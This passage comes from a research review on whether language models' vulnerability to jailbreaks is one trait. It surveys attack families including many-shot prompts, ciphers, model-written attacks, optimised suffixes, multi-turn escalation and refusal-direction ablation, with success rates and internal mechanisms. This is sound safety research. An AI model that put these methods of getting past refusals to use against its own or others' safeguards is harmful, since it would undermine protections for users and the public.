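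Real models could plausibly behave like this because safety training covers many topics, but mostly as ordinary requests in ordinary language. A model can therefore learn to refuse requests on many topics but still comply when they are phrased or formatted differently. The theory of mismatched generalisation predicts that models will be vulnerable mainly to such changes in form.

Conversely, finding separate dimensions for copyright, truthfulness and violence would not rule out a single trait of susceptibility to all attacks. Without an attack, a model might reproduce copyrighted text freely but refuse to help with violence. A single weakness could still determine how much every attack increased both behaviors.

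For this reason, most of the studies above provide little evidence about the single-trait hypothesis. MultiJail, HarmBench as the leaderboard uses it, and the isolated messages that Helm and colleagues sent all vary the harmful content. The isolated messages are especially easy to misread because they come from multi-turn attacks. Sent alone, a message lacks the conversation that made it an attack, which the researchers list as a limitation.

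### Languages as a form of disguise

One part of the MultiJail study does come close to varying the attack. Translation into a rare language is a form of obfuscation, and every request in the set exists in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter model to allow for this:

P(safe) = logistic(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

The new terms are γ, the difficulty of the language; τ, the extra difficulty of a particular request in that language; and δ, an adjustment to a particular model's ability in that language. If languages differed only in difficulty, δ would be zero for every model.

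The language in which models were most vulnerable varied. GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research on translation attacks would suggest. Grok models showed the opposite pattern, failing on 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English. Incomprehension doesn't explain Grok's result, because only about 2% of its responses in three rarer languages showed a failure to understand, and excluding these changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point.

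This is a real interaction between model and language, but it doesn't necessarily change the order of the models. Grok's 12% failure rate in Bengali is still higher than the average for any configuration from another company. A single trait could also produce shifts in opposite directions if requests in rare languages separated models less sharply, because the most and least vulnerable models would then move closer together. The equation above assumes that a request has the same discrimination in every language, so δ may absorb some of this effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek configurations were among the safest and were also most vulnerable in English.

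### Eleven attacks on one base model

Of the studies that fit factors or components, only *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses success under different attacks as the scores. But its main experiment concerns unlearning (training intended to remove specific knowledge from a model) rather than refusal. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They took eight checkpoints from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 versions.

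The researchers then measured how much each of 11 attacks raised a model version's score on a multiple-choice biology test. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six modified the model itself, for example by briefly retraining it or altering its internal activity.

Three components captured 89% of the variation in these gains. Che and colleagues conclude that resistance varies along only a few dimensions and that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, but the result still points to more than one dimension. The leading component mainly separated two kinds of harmful retraining from all the other attacks. Attacks that work in similar ways tended to cluster, but retraining on harmless text and removing some of the weights behaved more like attacks on the input than like other forms of tampering.

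Correlations among the five input attacks were very high, at 0.78 to 0.97, but the attacks were more alike than their names suggest, which weakens the evidence for a single trait. The researchers needed attacks that worked on any question, so they adapted them. GCG, two other automated searches and a modified version of PAIR each produced a fixed piece of text to add to every question, whereas ordinary PAIR rewrites the whole request. The fifth attack was a fixed human-written introduction. The researchers also tried many-shot and translation attacks, which would have been the most informative about separate weaknesses, but left them out because they consistently failed.

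The 65 versions are not independent either, because they all come from one base model and many are successive stages of the same training run. An early checkpoint has lost little knowledge, so every attack can recover only a little, and this alone makes the gains correlate. In the component analysis, the researchers reduced this problem by giving more weight to versions that had unlearned successfully without losing other abilities.

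The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private attack on the input, which most of the team could not access. Its success still correlated with that of two kinds of tampering, but less strongly than in the earlier results. The best retraining attack did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 versions. Retraining is therefore useful as a cautious upper estimate of how well such an attack would do, though it may not rank models in the same order.

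Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on refusal, which is much closer to this report's question. Three components captured 96% of the variation across only nine models, all based on Llama 3 8B. Nine models can differ in at most eight independent directions, so three components will capture a large share even if the attacks have little in common. One of the nine had also been modified to comply with any request, which tends to raise every correlation.

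Tampering results did not correlate reliably with input attack results in this small group, but they did correlate well with results from a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs. Nine related models are too few to decide between these findings.

### Factors for jailbreak families

None of these studies fits a factor model to success rates for role-play, many-shot prompts, obfuscation, optimised suffixes and multi-turn escalation across many separately trained models. The nearest substitute is a component analysis of the HarmBench rank correlations given earlier, which cover four attacks on 28 models. The first component explains 92% of the variance. When the success rate of plain requests is held constant, the first component explains 65% and the second about 15%.

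Even at 65%, the common component is dominant, and it comes from actual jailbreaks on models from many developers. But a sample of 28 models leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the component may look larger than it is because two of the four attacks, TAP and PAP, both rewrite the request.

A full item response analysis of attack families would need far more than the 192 models used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, although that collection was large by the standards of the field. When they split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench items that best separated the models in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Restricting extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Their data had one version of each request, and adding five attack families would multiply the number of items without adding any models.

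## How each attack family's success changes with model size and capability

Comparing models of different sizes also tests the single-trait hypothesis, and it needs fewer models than a factor analysis. If susceptibility is one trait, making a model larger should change its vulnerability to every attack family in the same direction. Experiments suggest instead that larger models are more vulnerable to many-shot prompts and some ciphers, but less vulnerable to attacks written by a weaker model. The evidence is uneven, though, and in much of it the larger models may also have had more safety training.

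### Many-shot prompts

The clearest case of vulnerability growing with size comes from models released in 2023. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues measured how improbable a harmful reply was after n examples of compliance and fitted this curve:

−log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how improbable the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly examples make it more likely, and K is the improbability that remains however many examples are added. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C determining its intercept and α its slope.

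In a comparison of five sizes of Claude 2.0, the larger models had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Larger models also tend to learn harmless tasks faster from examples.

Safety training mostly raised C and left α almost unchanged, even when the training data included harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. If K is zero, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which is 16 when α is 0.25 and 4 when α is 0.5. The same increase in C therefore protects a larger model less, because its α is higher.

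Which of two models is more vulnerable can also depend on how many examples the attack contains. Suppose a small model has C = 4 and α = 0.3, while a larger one with more safety training has C = 6 and α = 0.5. With four examples, the probability of a harmful reply is 7% for the small model and 5% for the large one. With 128 examples, the probabilities rise to 39% and 59%.

Anil and colleagues also ran the many-shot attack on HarmBench requests. It worked better on Claude 2.0 than any of HarmBench's own attacks, which rarely succeeded against that model. So a model can resist several attack families and still be weak against another. Without many-shot results for the other HarmBench models, we can't tell whether Claude 2.0 would rank differently against this attack.

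These results may be weak evidence about current products. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed example of a safe reply to the end of the prompt substantially reduces the attack's success on open and commercial models. Extrapolating power laws is also risky. Hughes and colleagues found a power law for repeated attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success on mid-sized open models does not follow a fixed one.

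### Ciphers and the ability to read them

Ciphers tend to fail against models that can't decode them, as GPT-3.5's Base64 results suggested. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left out an attack based on ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher, because none of the open models in the study could decode it. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could, and about a fifth of their responses to Base64 requests were at least somewhat harmful.

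But an attack can succeed even when the model doesn't decode the whole message. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both decoding and attack success on 50 requests. Each cell below gives the share of requests decoded, then the share that produced a harmful response. The first row shows requests with no cipher, only an added sentence that nudges the model to comply.

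| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge only | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Reversed words | 94% / 40% | 8% / 66% | 14% / 32% | 2% / 32% |
| Substituted words, with a key | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |

Gemini fully decoded only 8% of the reversed requests but gave harmful responses to 66%. Handa and colleagues think models often work out the meaning from a partial decoding. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have flagged some responses as harmful that didn't answer the request.

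The success rates in the table should be compared with each model's rate without a cipher. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest success rate, 88%, but it complied with 66% of requests without any cipher, and ROT13 cut that rate to 6%. On GPT-4o, the cipher accounted for the whole 40%. When Handa and colleagues layered one cipher on another, only GPT-4o could still decode the result, and its rate rose to 78%.

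*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found a similar pattern with attacks that asked the model to reply in cipher. When the model understood the question, these attacks were almost twice as successful as the same attacks with ordinary replies. Across all cases, there was no notable difference.

It helps to split the success rate into two parts:

ASR = P(understands the attack) × P(complies, given that it understands)

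Suppose a small model correctly decodes 10% of enciphered requests and complies with 80% of those, while a large one decodes 95% and complies with 30%. The attack succeeds 8% of the time on the small model and 28.5% on the large one, although the large model is much better at refusing the requests it decodes. A single trait could still determine how often a model complies with requests it has decoded, but the attack's success rate would be a poor measure of that trait. The small model's apparent safety would also disappear if its successor could decode the cipher.

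### Does a more capable model always do worse against ciphers?

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, tested bijection learning, which uses invented ciphers, at different levels of difficulty. The researchers conclude that more capable models are more severely jailbroken. Their success rates on 320 HarmBench requests don't show a steady rise, but they do show something more interesting for the single-trait hypothesis:

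| Model | Bijection learning | TAP | Transferred GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 30.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.6% |

The Spearman correlation between bijection learning and TAP is −0.9, so the ranking of models on one attack is nearly reversed on the other. Five models from two companies are a tiny sample, and the researchers tuned the cipher to each model. But they also allowed more bijection attempts on the GPT models (36 to 40, against 20 on Claude), which should have made those models look more vulnerable, not less.

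Capability mainly affected which cipher worked best. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were most vulnerable to ciphers that replace letters with numbers, and the other three models to ciphers that replace letters with other letters. In tests on Haiku and GPT-4o mini, replacing a moderate number of letters worked better than replacing very few or nearly all. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) likewise suggests that attacks work best when a request is obscure enough to get past safety training but clear enough for the model to answer. A more capable model may therefore be safer against an easy cipher but more vulnerable to a hard one.

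Decoding ability still mattered in 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual score on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. These results indicate how useful a jailbroken model's answers would be, but they don't measure how often the jailbreaks get past its refusals.

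A model that can read a cipher won't necessarily comply with the request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, 2026) tested six fixed templates, including Base64 and other disguises, on two recent Anthropic models. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. They also included role-play and a few-example prompt, so these rates don't measure obfuscation alone, but they show that the disguises rarely worked. Among the newest models, safety training probably explains more of the differences in vulnerability to common ciphers than decoding ability does.

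### Attacks written by another model

For attacks in which one model writes prompts against another, the trend is the opposite. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. They used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which together cover persuasion, role-play and multi-turn escalation. The attackers were open models, and the researchers removed their safety training so that the models would not refuse to write attacks.

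Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell steeply once a target outscored the strongest attacker. For each target, the researchers fitted:

logit(ASR) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

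With the median values they report, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker that scores 62% would break about 68% of requests to a target scoring 40%, 31% to a target with the same score as itself, and 9% to one scoring 80%. (These are success rates for the best of the four attacks, with up to 25 attempts.)

So the success rate of attacks on a model depends partly on the attacker. A study that uses the same attacker for every target will find that more capable models are safer, but that advantage may shrink against a better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. The evidence for this prediction is much weaker, because their study included no human attackers and a multiple-choice score is only a rough proxy for skill at manipulation.

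Franco's more recent results show that a weaker attacker can still do some damage. With open models of about 30 billion parameters writing the prompts, the two attacks that all three Anthropic models faced had these success rates:

| Model | TAP | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. It also faced a newer attacker model than the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The three models rank in the same order under both attacks, as expected if susceptibility were a single trait, but the gaps between them are much larger under PAP.

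### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering seem to follow both trends. The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched attack success rates on reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which all outscored the attackers. They also cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that using more computation for reasoning makes attacks less successful.

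Reasoning also helps models decode ciphers. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, OpenAI's o4-mini decoded more than 97% of requests in every cipher but one, and 81% of 1,583 harmful requests succeeded with at least one cipher. Trying several ciphers per request inflates the 81% figure, but reasoning still did not make this model safe against attacks that require reasoning.

### Optimised suffixes

Model size has little effect on the success of suffix attacks when models have no safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. In most tests, they fine-tuned the models to classify text, for example as spam or not, and counted a success when a suffix changed a correct answer to a wrong one, rather than when it jailbroke the model.

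On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On a word-length comparison task, size made no clear difference.

In the one real jailbreak test, attack success fell steadily as the size of safety-trained Qwen2.5 models increased. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so general willingness to comply can't explain the trend. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example of safety training.

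Their experiments with adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks against itself, support this. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation. At every size tested, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training computation by less than doubling its own. But attacking larger models took more computation, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage.

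### Opposite trends in one pool of models

| Attack family | As models become larger or more capable | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Success rises, and fewer examples are needed | One family of models from 2023 |
| Obfuscation | Rises once a model can read the disguise, then depends on safety training | Few direct comparisons by size |
| Role-play, persuasion and multi-turn, written by another model | Falls, steeply once the target outscores the attacker | Safety training differs between targets |
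| Optimised suffix | No reliable trend without safety training, falls with it | Only one family of safety-trained models |

Opposite trends with model size can hide a relationship between two attack families. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of small, medium and large models. On average, ciphers succeed 10%, 30% and 50% of the time against these three groups, and prompts from another model succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Within each size, each family's success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The next table shows the correlation between the two families' success rates across all the models, and what it would be if both rates fell by 20 points with each step up in size.

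| Correlation among models of the same size | Whole pool, opposite trends | Whole pool, same trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.89 |

Mixing models of different sizes can therefore hide or reverse a correlation, as capability did in the two-cause model. It can also create one if some of the models are barely trained. The high correlations calculated from HarmBench covered only four attacks, all of them suffixes, role-play or prompts from another model. Success with these types of attack falls with capability or shows no clear trend, so adding ciphers and many-shot prompts would probably have lowered the correlations.

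Averaging over attack families hides these trends too. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models, found a statistically non-significant correlation of −0.64 between size and overall attack success, and concluded that size doesn't reliably predict robustness. But with seven models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.22, so the data are also compatible with a strong negative correlation.

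### Size or safety training?

Developers often put more safety work into their larger and newer models, so differences in safety training may explain an apparent effect of size. Panfilov and colleagues could not separate the two effects because companies rarely disclose how much computation they spend on safety. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the fitted trend for target models excludes them.

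Howe and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting for the amount of safety training wouldn't solve the problem. If larger models learn more from the same safety data, part of the benefit of size appears only with safety training.

The confound affects some attack families more than others. Extra safety training should reduce success under any attack, so it could explain why capable models resist prompts from weaker models. It can't easily explain why many-shot attacks needed fewer examples to jailbreak larger Claude 2.0 models, or why GPT-4o was more vulnerable to layered ciphers than to single ones. If the larger Claude models did have more safety training, the effect of size on many-shot attacks was probably stronger than the measurements show.

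## Evidence from models' internal activations

Success rates show how often an attack works but not how it gets past a model's refusals. With open models, researchers can examine the calculations that lead to a refusal and check whether different attacks disrupt them in the same way. If every refusal depends on one internal decision, they should.

### Directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3 8B there are 4,096 of them, which define a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers often look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept, by comparing average activations:

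direction = mean over harmful requests − mean over harmless requests

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a weighted sum of the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model is running, to see whether the model's answers change. They can also ablate the direction, which means removing the part of the activations that lies along it.

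### One refusal direction

The best-known evidence for a common route comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they calculated a direction from its activations just before the reply to 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests (one refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous), and ablating it sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones.

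The researchers then removed the direction by editing the weights, and tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful responses to 79% of them, about as many as GCG obtained from the original model with a separate suffix for each request. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 80% without its usual system prompt but only 23% with it. The edited Llama 2 70B did so for 63% without the prompt and 4% with it. So something other than this direction seems to sustain Llama 2's refusals when the system prompt is present.

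Arditi and colleagues also found that optimised suffixes suppress the refusal direction. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues made four kinds of attack less successful by restoring the refusal signal.

### Vectors taken from jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for what different jailbreaks have in common. They tested 25 types on four open models with 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they subtracted the model's activations on each plain request from its activations on the jailbreak version, then averaged the differences to get what they call a jailbreak vector.

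The researchers then subtracted each vector from the model's activations during 20 previously successful jailbreaks of each type. The table shows the average share that still succeeded. A random vector of the same length served as a control.

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Role-play persona | 4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4% |
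| Imitation of a familiar website | 13% | 10% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

A vector derived from gibberish-suffix jailbreaks blocked role-play jailbreaks, and vice versa. Vectors also worked across jailbreaks based on competing objectives and those based on mismatched generalisation. Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks may operate through a similar internal mechanism.

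The result is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. A jailbreak vector points from refusal to compliance, so subtracting it pushes the model back towards refusal. That could block any attack, regardless of how it works. The researchers also left out Base64, ROT13 and multi-turn attacks, which are among the most likely to work differently.

Most of the jailbreak vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. For comparison, two vectors would have a similarity of 0.5 if each were the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part of the same length. The overlap is large, but some of it may have little to do with safety. For instance, it could partly reflect the fact that every jailbreak in the study adds text to the request or changes its form.

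### A shared final step with separate weaknesses

Even if every attack has to suppress the same refusal signal, susceptibility need not be a single trait. Suppose a plain harmful request raises a model's refusal signal above the level needed for refusal by a margin M, and an attack lowers the signal by D. The attack works if D is greater than M, so we can measure vulnerability as D − M. A model has the same M for every attack family, but D can differ between families. If D varies equally for two families, and independently of M and of the other family's D, the correlation between vulnerabilities to the two families is:

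r = variance of M / (variance of M + variance of D)

The correlation is 0.8 if the standard deviation of D is half that of M, and 0.2 if it is twice that of M, even though every model in this example has exactly one refusal direction. The correlation depends on how much models differ in their margins compared with how much they differ in their responses to particular attacks, and experiments on one model at a time can't measure that.

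Translation provides a real example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. Ablating a refusal direction derived from English greatly increased compliance in the other languages too. Directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai did the same, often raising compliance above 90%. Yet before any ablation, the models had quite different weaknesses:

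| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Llama complied less often than Qwen in English and German but more often in Korean and Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in languages other than English, which weakens the refusal signal. The final step that produces refusal is the same in every language, but the models differ in how well each language triggers it.

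Gemma was the safest of the three models in all four languages, as we would expect if jailbreak susceptibility were one trait, but three models are too few to estimate a correlation. The automated judge recorded only whether a model refused or complied, so some of the Yoruba answers counted as compliance may have been confused.

### Several refusal directions

Later work disputes that refusal has only one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that cones of directions govern refusal. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts, and any direction in a refusal cone can control refusal. Different attacks could therefore suppress refusal through different directions, although the existence of a cone doesn't show that they do.

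*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. Their directions in the model's activations differed, and those for safety refusals were more like each other than like the rest. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, with further features that shape the style of each kind.

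So two directions can differ geometrically and still affect the model's behaviour in nearly the same way, which makes a low cosine similarity between two attacks' directions weak evidence that the attacks exploit different weaknesses. The 11 kinds also differ in the reason for refusing rather than in the attack.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao and colleagues more seriously challenge the idea that jailbreaks work through a common route, because they found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Activations at the last token of the user's message mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while activations at the token that marks the end of the user's turn mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Steering experiments supported this distinction.

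*HARC* compared three attack families directly by measuring these two signals in Llama 3.1 8B during successful attacks, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B. The last column describes the signals while the model was writing its harmful answer.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
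| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The first and last rows fit the two-failure theory well. The persona left the model's recognition of harm intact, as expected with competing objectives, while code hid the harm from the model, as expected with mismatched generalisation.

The result for PAIR is puzzling because a model should refuse if its refusal signal is active before it starts its answer. Either the refusal direction doesn't fully measure the decision to refuse, or something later in the process overrode the signal. In both cases, not every jailbreak works by suppressing this signal.

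The study covers only one attack of each type and includes only successful attempts. It presents the comparison at layer 27, near the end of the model, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct. At layer 12 the two directions nearly coincide, so the attacks would be much harder to tell apart. The researchers report that the pattern holds across the range of layers where the directions are separate.

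A model can also stop refusing harmful requests but still recognise that they are harmful. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made two open models comply with nearly all harmful requests by changing their weights in three ways. Models trained by rewarding harmful answers still judged the requests to be violations of safety policy, while models trained to imitate harmful answers largely lost that ability.

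Instructing the models to reflect on safety first had a similarly uneven effect on Qwen. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harm score of the reward-trained version fell from 5.0 to 1.0, while that of the imitation-trained version fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. On Llama, the scores fell to 2.7 and 2.5 respectively, so the contrast disappeared. Because these attacks change the model itself, the results show that equally harmful models can differ internally, but not that different jailbreak prompts work through different internal mechanisms.

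### Multi-turn attacks

Two studies of multi-turn attacks seem to contradict each other. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied the Crescendo attack. They trained probes that distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones in single exchanges with at least 99.7% accuracy, then applied them to the final, harmful answers of five Crescendo conversations with Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened against jailbreaks.

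Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the text of the answer the same but varied how much of the preceding conversation the model saw. When the model saw more of the conversation, the probes classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. They suggest that each message keeps the model in a state typical of harmless conversation, so it never begins to refuse.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their harmfulness directions separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better in later turns, especially when the model's input included the whole conversation.

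Both findings could be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations during the answer, using probes trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez measured activations at the end of the user's message and got their clearest results with directions derived from multi-turn attacks. Long conversations may move the harmfulness signal to a direction that single-exchange probes miss. But activations can contain information about harm that doesn't affect whether the model refuses. Late messages may also be easier to classify because they state the harmful aim more openly, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge. The harmless test requests also include trivia questions, so some of the separation may reflect differences in topic.

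The directions also differed between the three attacks. Crescendo and ActorAttack had the most similar directions, while X-Teaming's was almost at right angles to both. If every difference in direction meant a different weakness, multi-turn escalation would count as several attack families. These results are correlational, and the researchers did not test whether changing the activations would stop the attacks.

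### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a common route. The researchers applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five open models. (The paper reports 10,800 attempts in total, though 35 × 300 is 10,500.) They then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On attack types included in the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

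The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of training in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted attack was between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the type of probe, and 74% to 79% for Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as not safety-trained. Guessing would score about 50%. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

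But a probe can also fail to transfer because it learned to recognise the attacks rather than the reason they succeed. Suppose we try two attacks on the same 300 requests, and one succeeds on 60% of them and the other on 5%. We train the probe on a balanced dataset of all 195 successes and 195 randomly chosen failures. A probe that labels every example of the first attack a success and every example of the second a failure will be correct on about 81% of this dataset. It won't be able to predict when a third attack succeeds, even if all three attacks work in exactly the same way.

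Attacks appear to be easy to recognise from activations. Ball and colleagues found that activations clustered by type of jailbreak, even for suffixes that differed between requests. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, report that jailbreak and harmless prompts also form separate clusters, with similar patterns across the models they studied, including base models, which have no safety training to defeat. They warn that this separation does not show what causes a jailbreak.

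The steering results of Kirch and colleagues suggest that their probes did learn something more general. On average, the models complied with 21% of 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing the activations towards what one type of probe associated with jailbreak success raised this to 41%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 5%. These requests contained no jailbreak, so the probe must have found something that also affects ordinary refusals. It may have learned a shared mechanism along with features of particular attacks that made its predictions unreliable on new ones. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features could exist which their probes did not capture.

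### Similar models share jailbreaks

Internal similarity can also help predict which models the same prompts will jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with 33 attacks on 313 requests, collecting ten responses to each prompt. They measured the similarity between two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and they treated the models as more similar the more these neighbours overlapped.

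For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs. They also trained models to imitate another model's answers to harmless instructions, which made the two models more similar internally. Jailbreaks found on the imitator then worked better on the original. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in models' representations, as well as gaps in safety training.

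This is good evidence that related models share weaknesses, but as with prompt-level correlations, those weaknesses could be unrelated to each other. The measure also combines all 33 attacks, so an attack that is strong on every model makes success easier to predict for any pair of models.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could repeat the probe experiment with equal numbers of successful and failed attempts for each attack, so that recognising the attack would no longer help the probe. If the probe still failed on new attacks, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger. If it succeeded, the original failure was probably due to surface features.

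For jailbreak vectors, researchers could instead remove the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction and test whether the rest still blocks other attacks. If it doesn't, the vectors transferred only because they restored refusal. Steering the model on harmless requests written in the same jailbreak formats would also show whether the vectors counteract the attacks or just make the model refuse more.

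Researchers could test where the routes differ by restoring the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal separately. If the *HARC* results are right, restoring refusal alone should stop persona attacks, while restoring harmfulness should do little because that signal is already active. Restoring harmfulness should help against requests hidden in code if the model normally refuses requests it recognizes as harmful. Yu and colleagues restored only the refusal signal, which could stop an attack by either route.

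None of these experiments alone would show whether models that are weak against one attack family tend to be weak against the others. To find out, researchers would have to measure the refusal margin, and how far each family reduces it, in dozens of separately trained models.

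## Experiments that train against one family and test on others

Developers sometimes train a defence on one kind of attack and report that it also stops others. Defence transfer is a fall in attack success for families that played no part in training or tuning the defence. If susceptibility is one trait, a defence that repairs the underlying weakness should protect against every family. But transfer concerns a change to one model, while a correlation between vulnerabilities to different families is measured across models, so either can exist without the other.

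### Transfer without correlation, and the reverse

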